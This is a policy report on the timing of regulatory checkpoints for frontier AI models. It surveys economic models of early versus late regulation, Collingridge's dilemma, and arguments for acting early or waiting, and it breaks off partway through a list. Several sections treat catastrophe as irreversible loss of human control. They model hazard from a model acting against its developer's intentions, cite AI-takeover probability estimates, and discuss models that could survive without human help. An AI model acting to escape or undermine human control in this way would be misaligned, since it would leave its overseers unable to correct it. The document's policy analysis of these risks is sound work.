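# When and where to place regulatory checkpoints in AI development

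## What a checkpoint is and the stages at which one can be placed

A regulatory checkpoint is a point in the development or use of an artificial intelligence (AI) model at which the developer must report, submit to testing or obtain approval before continuing. Similar rules have long applied in other industries, such as the requirement that drug companies get approval before selling a medicine and rocket operators before a launch. Most proposals for AI checkpoints concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time. A single frontier model can write software, answer questions about biology and operate a computer. Its developer cannot list all its uses in advance and learns much of what it can do only by testing it once it exists. This makes it difficult to decide where to place a checkpoint, because a regulator can examine only a plan before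 training but may be too late to prevent harm if it waits until the public is using the model.

### The four parts of a checkpoint

A checkpoint has a trigger, a stage, a question and a consequence. The trigger is a measurement, such as an amount of computation or a test score, that activates the checkpoint when it reaches a set threshold. The stage is the point in the model's life cycle at which the checkpoint applies. The developer, an outside tester or an official must then answer a question about the model, and the consequence is what the developer may or must do next, depending on the answer. Two laws with the same trigger and threshold can still differ greatly if one requires the developer to submit a form and the other requires it to wait for permission.

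The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains a working example of a checkpoint. The code is voluntary, and developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories run light, often automated tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. They choose and justify these points themselves, using measures such as elapsed time, training computation, stage of development and user access. Before placing the model on the market, they must also carry out a full assessment, in which they identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. The trigger for this assessment is the plan to put the model on the market, the stage is just before release, and the question is whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The developer answers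 the question itself and reports its measures to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models.

Avin's *AI Regulation* includes a flow chart for a national regime in which developers need permission to train a high-risk model, and training a very high-risk one is a serious crime. A developer with permission first trains a small version and submits it to outside evaluators. If that version shows unexpected risky behaviour, the developer stops development and reports to the national regulator. Otherwise, the developer may train larger versions, with further evaluations along the way.

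Avin's chart also uses "checkpoints" in the machine-learning sense, for copies of a model that developers save during training. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the traces that AI systems leave for forensic investigators, explains that developers keep these intermediate results because training is expensive and may take several attempts. This report calls such a copy a "saved version". A saved version places no obligation on anyone, but it is useful to a regulator because testers can examine it while training continues. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists snapshots of this sort among the evidence that an auditor would want.

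### Training, inference and FLOP

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight or parameter. Training adjusts these numbers over an enormous number of examples until the model performs well. Inference is the use of the model after training, for example to answer a question someone types.

Both use computing power, or "compute". The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, whereas a chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) justify using this total on the grounds that it is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied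 by the number of training examples, so one figure reflects both. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large body of data typically takes about 10^23 FLOP. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk".

A training compute total leaves out the compute used to run the model, and this omission has become more important. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred independent experts, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from refinements after the main training run and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

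### The stages of a frontier model's life

Before training there are plans, budgets and chips, but no model. A regulator could ask for design documents, the developer's own risk assessment and, if the developer rents its hardware, contracts and payment records. These show the project's size and the developer's intentions, but they allow only a forecast of what the model will be able to do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a checkpoint at this stage that would become stricter as risks grew. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs, later submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, and eventually need approval. A government can also regulate the developer's suppliers. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, place chip makers, cloud companies and data suppliers upstream of the developer,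 and warn that interventions become less precise the further upstream they go. For example, an order for chips looks much the same whether the buyer wants to forecast the weather or write malicious software.

The next stage is pre-training, in which tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process text, images and other data for weeks or months to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that the Commission treats a model's life as starting at the beginning of the large pre-training run. The developer can now count the operations actually performed, track the model's error rate and test saved versions. Those tests are informative but incomplete, because a base model has not yet learned to follow instructions reliably.

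In post-training, developers train the base model further on selected examples and reward it for good answers, alternating between training and testing until they are satisfied. They then connect it to other software, including filters that block harmful requests and tools that let it browse the web or run programs. From this point, a capability evaluation is a test of what something close to the product can do in a field such as hacking or biology. The result still depends on elicitation, the work of getting the model to show its full ability. A tester who leaves out the tools may underrate the system that customers will use.

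The developer's own staff are usually the first to use a model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes companies deploying their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release, a period that rules written around release can miss. The company has full records of this use, but outsiders have almost none. In many cases, the company then lets selected customers or testers use the model through a monitored connection. Their use begins to provide evidence from outside the company, and few people would notice if the model were withdrawn at this stage.

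External release can take two forms, which leave a regulator with very different options. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, it can log requests, tighten filters or switch the model off. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model where no one is monitoring, users can strip out its safeguards more easily, and nobody can recall it. A regulator therefore cannot have a model withdrawn for failing a checkpoint that comes after its weights are published.

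Use after release yields information that no earlier stage can supply. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides it into data on how other companies build the model into their products, on how the model is used in particular applications, and on impacts and incidents. Developers also keep adjusting the model after release, which returns it to post-training. Staeves and colleagues chose not to put their stages in a fixed order because developers interweave, revisit and sometimes skip them in practice. A law that attaches a duty to a stage must therefore define when that stage begins and specify whether an updated model has to pass the checkpoint again.

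### When a rule applies and when someone examines compliance

*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) reduces this sequence to three periods: before training (ex-ante), between training and deployment (ex-interim), and after deployment (ex-post). It also separates two choices that people debating regulation tend to conflate. "Rule timing" is the period whose conduct a rule governs, and "scrutiny timing" is the period in which somebody checks whether the developer complied. Scrutiny can happen in the same period as the conduct or a later one, but not an earlier one, so six of the nine combinations are possible.

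| Period the rule governs | When compliance is examined | Example from Gillis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Before training | A licensing body checks a restriction on the data a model may use |
| Before training | Between training and deployment | An assessor verifies the same restriction on the finished model |
| Before training | After deployment | Investigators look into the data once the model has caused harm |
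| Between training and deployment | Between training and deployment | The developer documents and reports an explanation of the model's weights before deployment |
| Between training and deployment | After deployment | Investigators examine whether badly trained parameters caused unequal treatment of different groups |
| After deployment | After deployment | An impact analysis measures the model's actual effect on different groups |

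They favour rules that apply after a model has been trained but before it has harmed anyone. Restrictions written before training are rigid because whoever writes them has not seen the model, and penalties for bad outcomes are blunt because outcomes depend partly on luck. Regulators can seldom test human judgement before it does harm, since a loan officer's way of deciding, for example, is not written down anywhere for an inspector to examine.

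Their example is a lender that trains a credit-scoring model and then chooses a risky or a conservative lending policy. The regulator values the risky policy at 5 in a strong economy and −1 in a weak one, and the conservative policy at 2 in both. The lender earns 6 in a strong economy and 2 in a weak one from the risky policy, and 4 and 1 from the conservative policy, so it always prefers the risky policy. The training data contain information about the economy. With probability 1/4 they show that it will certainly be weak; otherwise the chance of a strong economy is 2/3. The regulator would like the lender to choose the conservative policy when the data show a weak economy and the risky policy otherwise, when it is worth 2/3 × 5 − 1/3 × 1 = 3 on average. An audit of the model costs the regulator an amount c, while the simpler rules cost nothing to enforce.

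| Regime | Regulator's expected payoff | Lender's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2 | 4 |
| Ban on the risky policy before training | 2 | 2.5 |
| Heavy penalty (profit falls to −6) after a bad outcome | 2 | 2.5 |
| Audit between training and deployment | 2.75 − c | 3.75 |
| Same rule, with an audit only after a bad outcome | 2.75 − c/4 | 3.75 |

The ban loses the gains of good times, and so does the heavy penalty, because it makes the lender cautious even after a hopeful hint. The audit lets the regulator match the policy to the hint, and it beats the simpler regimes when c is below 0.75.

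That condition is the usual summary of the result, but the same arithmetic favors late scrutiny over early scrutiny. If the regulator audits only after a bad outcome, it pays for audits a quarter as often, and the regime remains worthwhile until c reaches 3. A milder penalty works better still. If a bad outcome cuts the lender's profit to 0 instead of −6, the risky policy still earns the lender 4 on average after the hopeful hint, against 3 for the conservative one. After the bad hint, it earns 0 against 1. The lender therefore chooses the risky policy after the hopeful hint and the conservative one after the bad hint, as the regulator wants, and the regulator collects 2.75 without auditing anyone. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that the milder penalty would work in this instance, but reply that it could fail if a strong economy might still follow a bad hint, because a firm with limited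 liability may gamble on the good result.

The argument for examining a model before deployment thus depends on penalties being too small or too late to influence how the developer acts before release. This is debatable for credit scoring but easier to believe for a frontier model, since a widely available tool for making weapons could do more damage than its developer could ever pay for.

Other features of frontier models weaken the case for the middle period. In the worked example the regulator can see which policy the lender has chosen, but a regulator facing a large neural network may have to rely on simplified descriptions or a limited set of tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", in which test results before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. Gillis and colleagues see more reason for restrictions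 before training when the regulator knows little about what training will produce and its interests diverge sharply from the developer's, conditions they connect with fears of existential risk. They also concede that repeated testing and small-scale internal use blur the line between development and deployment. Months of work by a frontier model inside its own company could count as either.

### Collingridge's dilemma

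The difficulty of deciding when to control a technology is older than AI. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, gave the best-known account of it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

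Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Later generations could measure the damage, but by then so much depended on the car that change was very hard. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political reason: groups with an interest in keeping the technology as it is gather around it and resist control.

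The dilemma applies to both a single model and AI as a whole, but it is milder for a single model because testers can examine it between training and release, when few people depend on it yet. AI as a whole has no such interval, because customers and investors already rely on one generation of models while developers train the next.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended keeping several technical options open and making decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover mistakes quickly and cheaply and undo them at little cost. A threshold that a regulator can revise within months fits that advice better than one fixed in statute. Croy objects that ease of correction costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend on it without some forecast of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge thought impossible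 early on. Croy answers that most technologies lie somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late, and that finding out where a particular one lies requires evidence.

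## Estimating whether to act early or wait

A regulator can compare acting now with waiting by calculating the expected cost of each, which is the sum of each possible outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. Suppose a new kind of model is dangerous with probability p, and the danger causes harm H unless prevented. A checkpoint prevents the harm entirely and costs c, including paperwork, delay and lost benefits. If the regulator waits, evidence of the danger emerges in time with probability r, and the regulator then introduces the checkpoint at the same cost.

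Acting now costs c whether or not the model is dangerous. Waiting costs nothing if the model is safe. If it is dangerous, the regulator either misses the evidence, and society suffers H, or sees it and pays c. Acting now is therefore better when

c < p(1 − r)H + prc

Take p = 0.1, H = 100 and c = 1. If r is 0.8, waiting costs 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2 for the missed danger and 0.1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.08 for the late checkpoint. The total of 2.08 is about twice the cost of acting now. If r is 0.95, waiting costs only 0.595 and becomes the better choice. The two options cost the same near r = 0.91, so a regulator facing a one-in-ten chance of a harm a hundred times larger than the cost of the rule could reasonably wait if it would catch more than about 91% of dangers before they did damage.

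The break-even value of r moves with the other inputs:

| Case | Waiting is cheaper if r is above |
|---|---|
| p = 0.1, H = 100, c = 1 | 0.91 |
| Harm ten times as large (H = 1,000) | 0.99 |
| Danger a fifth as likely (p = 0.02) | 0.51 |
| Checkpoint five times as costly (c = 5) | 0.53 |
| Checkpoint prevents only half the harm | 0.82 |

People who want to act early usually have in mind the case in the second row, where the harm is so vast that almost no warning system is good enough. People who want to wait usually think that the danger is unlikely, that the checkpoint is expensive, or that it would not work well. If pH is less than c, waiting has the lower expected loss even if no evidence ever arrives.

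The example treats p and r as known, although people disagree about both. It includes only one danger and one decision, whereas a regulator can tighten or loosen a rule many times. It also assumes that the late checkpoint costs the same as the early one. If Collingridge was right that control becomes more expensive as people come to depend on a technology, this assumption makes waiting look better than it is. At r = 0.95, waiting remains cheaper only if the late checkpoint costs less than about 5.3 times as much as the early one. The assumption could also understate the case for waiting, because a regulator that has seen the danger may design a cheaper and better rule.

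The example also leaves out the option of spending money to improve r. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend that governments hold back from heavy rules for now and develop the ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear. With the numbers above and r at 0.8, the regulator's best choice is to act, at a cost of 1. If better staff and testing raised r to 0.95, its best choice would be to wait, at a cost of 0.595, so the improvement is worth up to 0.405. However, a government may learn little about unreleased models unless companies have to report on them, and a duty to report is itself a light checkpoint.

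Economists call the ability to postpone an irreversible decision a real option, and they treat it as an asset. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies the idea to companies adopting AI, and repeats a warning from Adner and Levinthal (2004) that postponement is a true option only if the person waiting has a credible right to act later, a limit on losses in the meantime and a real decision to make when the time comes. A regulator that waits while a developer publishes a model's weights has no such option for that model, because it cannot recall the weights.

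Climate economists study the same choice. In an exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting lowers the expected cost of climate policy in proportion to the uncertainty that new evidence removes, unless the penalty for late action is large enough to cancel the gain. Waiting can be best if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if they learn slowly and the climate could tip quickly. For AI, the speed of learning depends on how people learn about the danger. They may learn by waiting, as researchers study the technology over time, or by doing, because some effects appear only when companies build larger models or more people use them. Economic models of AI regulation lead to different advice largely because they rest on different assumptions about how people learn.

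### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) models an economy that can switch from an old technology to a new one, sector by sector. The new technology's productivity grows faster, but it may turn out to have widespread harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have already switched cannot switch back. The damage in those sectors is proportional to the technology's capability, since a more powerful tool does more harm when misused.

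Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will happen. If one is coming, it has a constant chance λ of arriving each year, so every quiet year makes people more confident that none is coming. A sector should switch to the new technology when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance that the disaster arrives now, times the chance of being unable to switch back, times the long-run harm of being stuck with the technology. Few sectors should switch early on, when the expected loss is high. More should follow as confidence grows, starting with those where misuse would do the least damage. Adoption should be gradual and speed up only once society is fairly sure that no disaster will come.

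In their numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 percent. If a disaster is coming, it is expected after 20 years, and half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year. If the new one grows by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8 percent, full adoption should take almost 60.

Faster growth in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. A faster-growing technology does more damage if the disaster comes, because its capability for harm grows too. Its benefits are also very large and lie further in the future, so a delay of a few years takes away only a small part of them. In the first years, however, faster growth can justify more adoption, because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner, and the reasons for caution dominate only later.

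Without regulation, companies in this model would move too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a suitable restriction on the most dangerous sectors until a set date, with other sectors left free to choose, is better than no rule. This supports a checkpoint that covers dangerous uses first and is relaxed by the regulator as evidence of safety builds up.

The periods of 40 and 60 years depend heavily on the assumed speed of learning. If the disaster is expected after two years instead of 20, with the slower growth rate and everything else unchanged, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula gives full adoption after about eleven and a half years. They chose their values for illustration and acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the true ones. They also assume that people learn equally fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does, but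 concede that early adoption might speed up learning.

### Learning by doing

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the opposite assumption. In its model, a planner chooses how widely society uses AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out after the first period equals the share of society that has adopted it. With no adoption, the planner learns nothing by waiting.

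Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, harmful AI does damage of 4, and the probability of harm is 0.26. The planner values a benefit in the second period at 0.9 of one today. The expected damage in a single period is 1.04, slightly more than the benefit, so a planner who could not learn would stay out. But if everybody adopts AI in the first period, the planner loses 0.04 on average and finds out for certain whether AI is harmful. If it is safe, which has probability 0.74, the planner gets the benefit again in the second period, which adds 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.666 on average. Full adoption is therefore worth about 0.63, compared with nothing for staying out.

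This assumes that the planner can withdraw AI once the harm is known. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption is worth −0.076, because the planner cannot stop the harm after learning of it. The best choice is then to adopt at about 47 percent of full scale in the first period, which is worth 0.12. Gans summarises how the chance to learn changes first-period adoption, compared with a world where learning is impossible. In his summary, an optimistic planner expects the benefit to exceed the damage, and "lab learning" means learning by waiting.

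| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By doing | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The pessimist in the irreversible case adopts faster only if the probability of harm is not too high. The optimist holds back only if that probability is not too low. With the numbers above, full adoption in the first period remains the best choice when the probability of harm is below about 0.15, so irreversibility alone does not justify waiting.

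Gans thinks laboratory study works well where laboratory conditions resemble those outside, as with medicines and building materials, but less well where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A teacher cannot learn from a laboratory study how years of chatbot access will affect students' motivation, and a social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial.

Gans's argument is much weaker for catastrophes. If the damage is 1,000 instead of 4, a 1 percent probability of harm makes the expected loss in the first period 9, while the most the planner can gain in the second is 0.9. The planner should not adopt the technology, even though adoption would be informative. Gans is concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which he regards as similar to those of earlier information technologies.

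The model also assumes that learning is proportional to use, so a release to 5 percent of users reveals harm only 5 percent of the time. If a small, closely monitored trial could reveal most harms, society could learn nearly as much while exposing far fewer people. The case for learning by doing would then support a limited release with a checkpoint before the wider one. It would favour immediate full release only for harms that appear at scale, such as effects on elections or the job market.

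### A cap that moves with the evidence

In both models the planner and the public learn together, but in practice a developer usually learns first and may have reasons to withhold what it learns. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) considers a regulator that does not know what a company will discover, how quickly, or whether it will discover anything. The company learns only by developing the technology further, and it tends to want more development than the regulator does. The level of development could represent training compute.

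One way to choose a rule is to work out, for each candidate, which way of learning would turn out worst for society, and then pick the rule whose worst result is least bad. By this standard, the best rule is an up-front fee combined with a hard limit on development. Below the limit, the company pays nothing extra for going further, so it remains free to stop when it finds bad news. At the limit, it has to stop however good its news is. This protects society from a company that always finds just enough encouragement to continue when a regulator with the same evidence would have stopped.

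*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning by waiting. The company now chooses a level of the technology in each period and can never return to a lower one. Raising the level gives the company information but commits society to at least that level. Pausing also gives it information but delays the benefits. In each period, the regulator sets a cap at the level it would choose, given its evidence so far, if it controlled the technology directly. The company may not exceed the cap and faces no penalty below it.

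Their first theorem is that this adjustable speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across all the ways the company might learn and a wide class of company preferences. The proof begins with a company that knows no more than the regulator. No rule can then do better than direct control by the regulator, so no rule can guarantee a better result than direct control would give. The rest of the proof shows that the speed limit always does at least that well. If the company goes as fast as the limit allows, the result is the one the regulator would have chosen. If it goes more slowly, it does so because its own evidence makes slowing down seem worthwhile. A company that cares less than society about harm, or gains more from success, would slow down only when society also gains from it.

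The second theorem concerns a regulator that cannot commit to a plan. Legislatures change, and a government can seldom promise what its successor will do. The regulator may announce a tax or a limit today and prefer a different one next year, and a company that expects the change will act on it now. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where another rule for the remaining periods would be at least as good in every case and better in some. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adjustable speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that also gives the best worst-case guarantee.

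A checkpoint with a movable threshold comes close to such a rule. Developers could build freely up to a certain level of training compute or capability, but would then have to wait until the regulator had reviewed the evidence and raised the threshold. This comes closer than a threshold fixed in statute, which the regulator could not adjust, or a fee that rises steadily with model size, which would not require developers to stop at any point.

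The theorems do not give a value for the cap. A regulator has to calculate it from its own estimates of the danger and the benefits, and a badly informed regulator will choose a bad cap. The cap gives the best worst-case result, but a regulator that knew how the company learned could design a rule that did better on average. The model has a single company and no foreign rival, and it assumes that nobody can undo a step once the company has taken it. The paper also does not conclude that governments should slow AI down now. It says the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models seems premature in hindsight, because stronger systems have since caused no significant harm and have taught people a great deal. A regulator that shared this view might set the cap well above what any company plans to build.

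### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

Waiting may also give researchers time to make a technology safer. Gan (2026) models this possibility in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In the model, a regulator promises a ceiling on the danger in any month and a deadline for each stage of AI progress. No stage may arrive more than a set number of months late, since a longer delay could let a rival take the lead. Gan asks when a regulator can keep both promises.

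The model measures danger as a monthly hazard, which is the chance that a catastrophe happens this month if it has not happened yet. Gan uses "catastrophe" to mean an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 0.01 a month totals 0.12 over a year. The probability of a catastrophe in that year is then 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

Part of the hazard, which Gan calls state hazard, comes from operating the current model. Each additional month of use gives the model more chances to act against its developer's intentions. Another part, step hazard, comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on the size of the advance, not on how long it takes. A checkpoint that halts training removes step hazard during the halt, but state hazard continues because the current model remains in use. When training resumes,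 the step is as dangerous as before unless researchers have used the time to make it safer.

Slowing AI development can raise risk as well as lower it. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieves nothing, a rule that slows development throughout raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer operating each dangerous model. A year's pause at the very beginning still lowers the probability by 4.7 points, because the early models are fairly safe and the company resumes with more computing power, so it passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster. The same pause begun in month 15 raises the probability by 7.7 points. These results assume that a fast advance is no more dangerous than a slow one of the same size, which is open to doubt.

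If safety research works, it produces knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later model. The regulator can keep both promises only if researchers produce enough of this knowledge before the deadline. In the scenario, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month without any safety research, about 57 times the ceiling of 0.0492. Research has to halve that hazard about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. If the company devotes all of its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, so 30 months are available.

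That appears to leave plenty of room, but the 2.9 months depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. If its productivity is below 0.57 of the value Gan uses, even 30 months of nothing but safety research will not be enough, and no rule can keep both promises. Gan finds a policy that keeps both if productivity is at least 0.69 of that value. Under this policy, the company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. Gan leaves open whether any policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

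Under this policy, customers receive nothing until development finishes in month 30, so they lose all of the first two years' services and 13 percent of the value of services over five years. A regulator with better evidence that safety research is productive could choose a policy that causes customers smaller losses.

| Policy | Productivity of safety research (Gan's value = 1) | Probability of catastrophe | Five-year services lost |
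|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 | 75% | None |
| A year of safety research, then development with all spare computing power on safety | 0.69 | 8% | 13% |
| The same policy | 1 | 2% | 13% |
| The cheapest policy of this kind that keeps both promises | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |

Gan's main comparison is 8 percent against 75 percent, but those figures assume different productivities. At equal productivity the gap is wider, at 2 percent against 75. The ceiling alone guarantees far less safety than either policy achieves, because a hazard that stayed at 0.0492 for all 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe.

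These numbers all rest on judgments, not measurements, in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for American regulation from a group that forecasts AI development. The group put the probability of catastrophe at 75 percent if companies go at full speed from an AI that automates software engineering to one that surpasses top experts at nearly everything, and at 40 percent under a regime in which outside assessors cap each company's risk. Gan inferred the productivity of safety research from the difference, after making a further assumption about what that regime would amount to. Other estimates are much lower. Gan cites forecasters who gave a 25 percent chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians between 5 and 10 percent.

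A lower probability of catastrophe does not change the limits of 0.57 and 0.69, as long as the regulator tightens the ceiling in proportion. If development at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18, the share of five-year services that customers lose under the year-long policy changes to 43 percent. The policy also depends on early research still protecting later models. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as models advance, the required productivity rises from 0.69 to 1.07, which is higher than the AI Futures Project's judgments imply researchers would achieve.

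This uncertainty also affects when to pause. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its results stay useful, a year's pause for that research works best at the very beginning, when it lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. If research becomes three times as productive on stronger models and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best start moves to month 9. Waiting until then helps only slightly, lowering the risk to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for pausing at the beginning.

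### What a regulator would have to measure

These models differ mainly in where they assume knowledge about danger comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman assume it comes only with time and recommend gradual adoption. Gans assumes it comes only from use and often recommends faster adoption. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow both and look for a rule that works even when the mix is unknown. Gan models reducing a danger rather than discovering it, so the value of delay depends on what researchers do with the time. None of them uses data to estimate how fast learning happens.

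A regulator choosing between Acemoglu and Lensman's advice and Gans's would need to know how many serious problems testers find before release, and how many appear only once people use a model. It could record each problem, with the date, the number of users at the time and whether an earlier test had looked for it. If most problems appeared in the first weeks of a small trial, the regulator could reasonably require such a trial before wider release. If they appeared only among millions of users, the regulator would learn little by holding a model back. The record should also show how much harm continued after the developer withdrew or repaired the model, because Gans's case for speed is strongest when withdrawal works.

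To use Gan's model, the regulator would have to measure how much a month of safety research reduces dangerous behaviour, and whether the same methods still work on the next, stronger AI model. Developers could test the second by applying a method to several generations of AI models and comparing the results. For a catastrophe that has never happened, both measurements would have to rely on substitutes, such as near misses and dangerous behaviour in tests. The regulator would then have to judge how closely these resemble a real catastrophe.

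## Finding out what waiting would forfeit and what acting early would cost

The formal models assume values for how much harder a late checkpoint would be and how well an early one would work, but a regulator has to find these things out. People who want to act early point to options that governments could lose for good, while people who want to wait point to rules that went out of date before they took effect.

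### Fifteen ways to lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they agreed that they had to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which favours restraint and has published plans for achieving it. The paper considers an international agreement under which states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that would undermine the compute limit, and let rival states verify all of this. Barnett describes 15 developments, or "pathways", that would make this agreement harder or impossible to carry out, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

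| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Existing chips that nobody can track; new chip production that nobody can track | Ways of cheating chip monitoring |
| Weakening thresholds | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI, including models that gain ability by running longer | Training spread across many small clusters; failure of limits on research | |
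| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without human help | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; refusal of international inspection; weak enforcement |

The hardware pathways matter because a government cannot monitor chips it cannot find. Smugglers leave no formal records, states that expect a ban may stockpile chips, and few armies would open their data centres to foreign inspectors. For now, a handful of factories make almost all advanced AI chips, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Even if those data centres keep most of it, the danger could grow, because a hidden stock of chips big enough for one large training run might defeat the agreement.

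A compute limit also becomes less effective as developers learn to reach the same level of ability with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need a hundredth of that in a little over four years at the lower rate, or in less than 14 months at the higher rate. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually a dangerous training run could fit on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor.

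The political pathways would remove the will to act or the means of cooperating. Voters and businesses may come to rely on AI, and companies that profit from it will lobby against regulation. A war between the United States and China could end the diplomacy needed for mutual inspection. Barnett rates three of these five pathways as reversible, because a frightened government can change its position faster than it can collect chips that are already scattered.

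### Why a trained model is harder to contain

All three pathways in the dangerous-models group are almost impossible to reverse. Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause large-scale harm itself, could substantially help someone build a model that would, or could be modified to do either. A model that automates AI research could therefore qualify even if it couldn't make a weapon.

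Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. Before training, a government therefore has to watch only the few sites large enough for the job, whereas afterwards it has to watch every small cluster that could run a copy. Copying is easy because the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies, because developers spread the model across different chips and save versions as they go. Even a developer that deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival state, because nobody has found a way to verify deletion.

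In Barnett's table of how the pathways affect one another, eight of the other fourteen can lead directly to the training of a dangerous model. If Barnett is right, governments' last chance to control such a model easily comes before anyone can test it.

That conclusion depends on how much certainty a government needs. A state that must be sure its rivals have no copy of a model has good reason to stop the training run. A national regulator that wants a developer to add safeguards can still require them after training, provided that the weights remain secure on the developer's servers. Barnett accepts that comprehensive monitoring of training matters less in a regime based on liability or on reporting test results. A checkpoint for individual models also wouldn't preserve every option in the table, because training methods will keep improving unless governments restrict research too.

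Barnett gives no probability or date for any of the pathways, and says there are no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a model could set off dangerous AI research by itself. Barnett concludes that governments should act before the signs are clear. But the same uncertainty makes it impossible to say how much would be lost by waiting another year, so Barnett's argument offers little help in deciding how much to spend on acting now.

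Barnett recommends fairly modest measures. Governments would track chips, control exports of chip-making equipment, pay for research on monitoring, and begin talks between the United States and China. They would also require developers to report capabilities, incidents and hardware, and would protect employees who report problems. These recommendations support an early duty to report much more strongly than an early duty to obtain approval.

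### Ball's case for waiting

Dean Ball, an American policy writer, made the opposite case in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, published while California was considering SB 1047, a 2024 bill aimed at catastrophic harm from future models. Ball thought the bill was premature because, if later models proved dangerous, legislators could then write a rule that fitted the actual danger. The evidence would probably also prompt the federal government to act, and Ball considered it better placed than California to regulate frontier AI. Ball also argued that passing the bill would set a precedent for regulating other new technologies based on speculation.

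Ball argued that waiting would be disastrous only if three things were all true:

1. Models would leap from doing little harm to causing catastrophes, on the scale of the bill's $500 million in damage.
2. Those models would be out of control, because a developer published the weights of a leading model, an open-weight developer copied a dangerous closed one, a company controlled its own model badly, or a malicious group built one.
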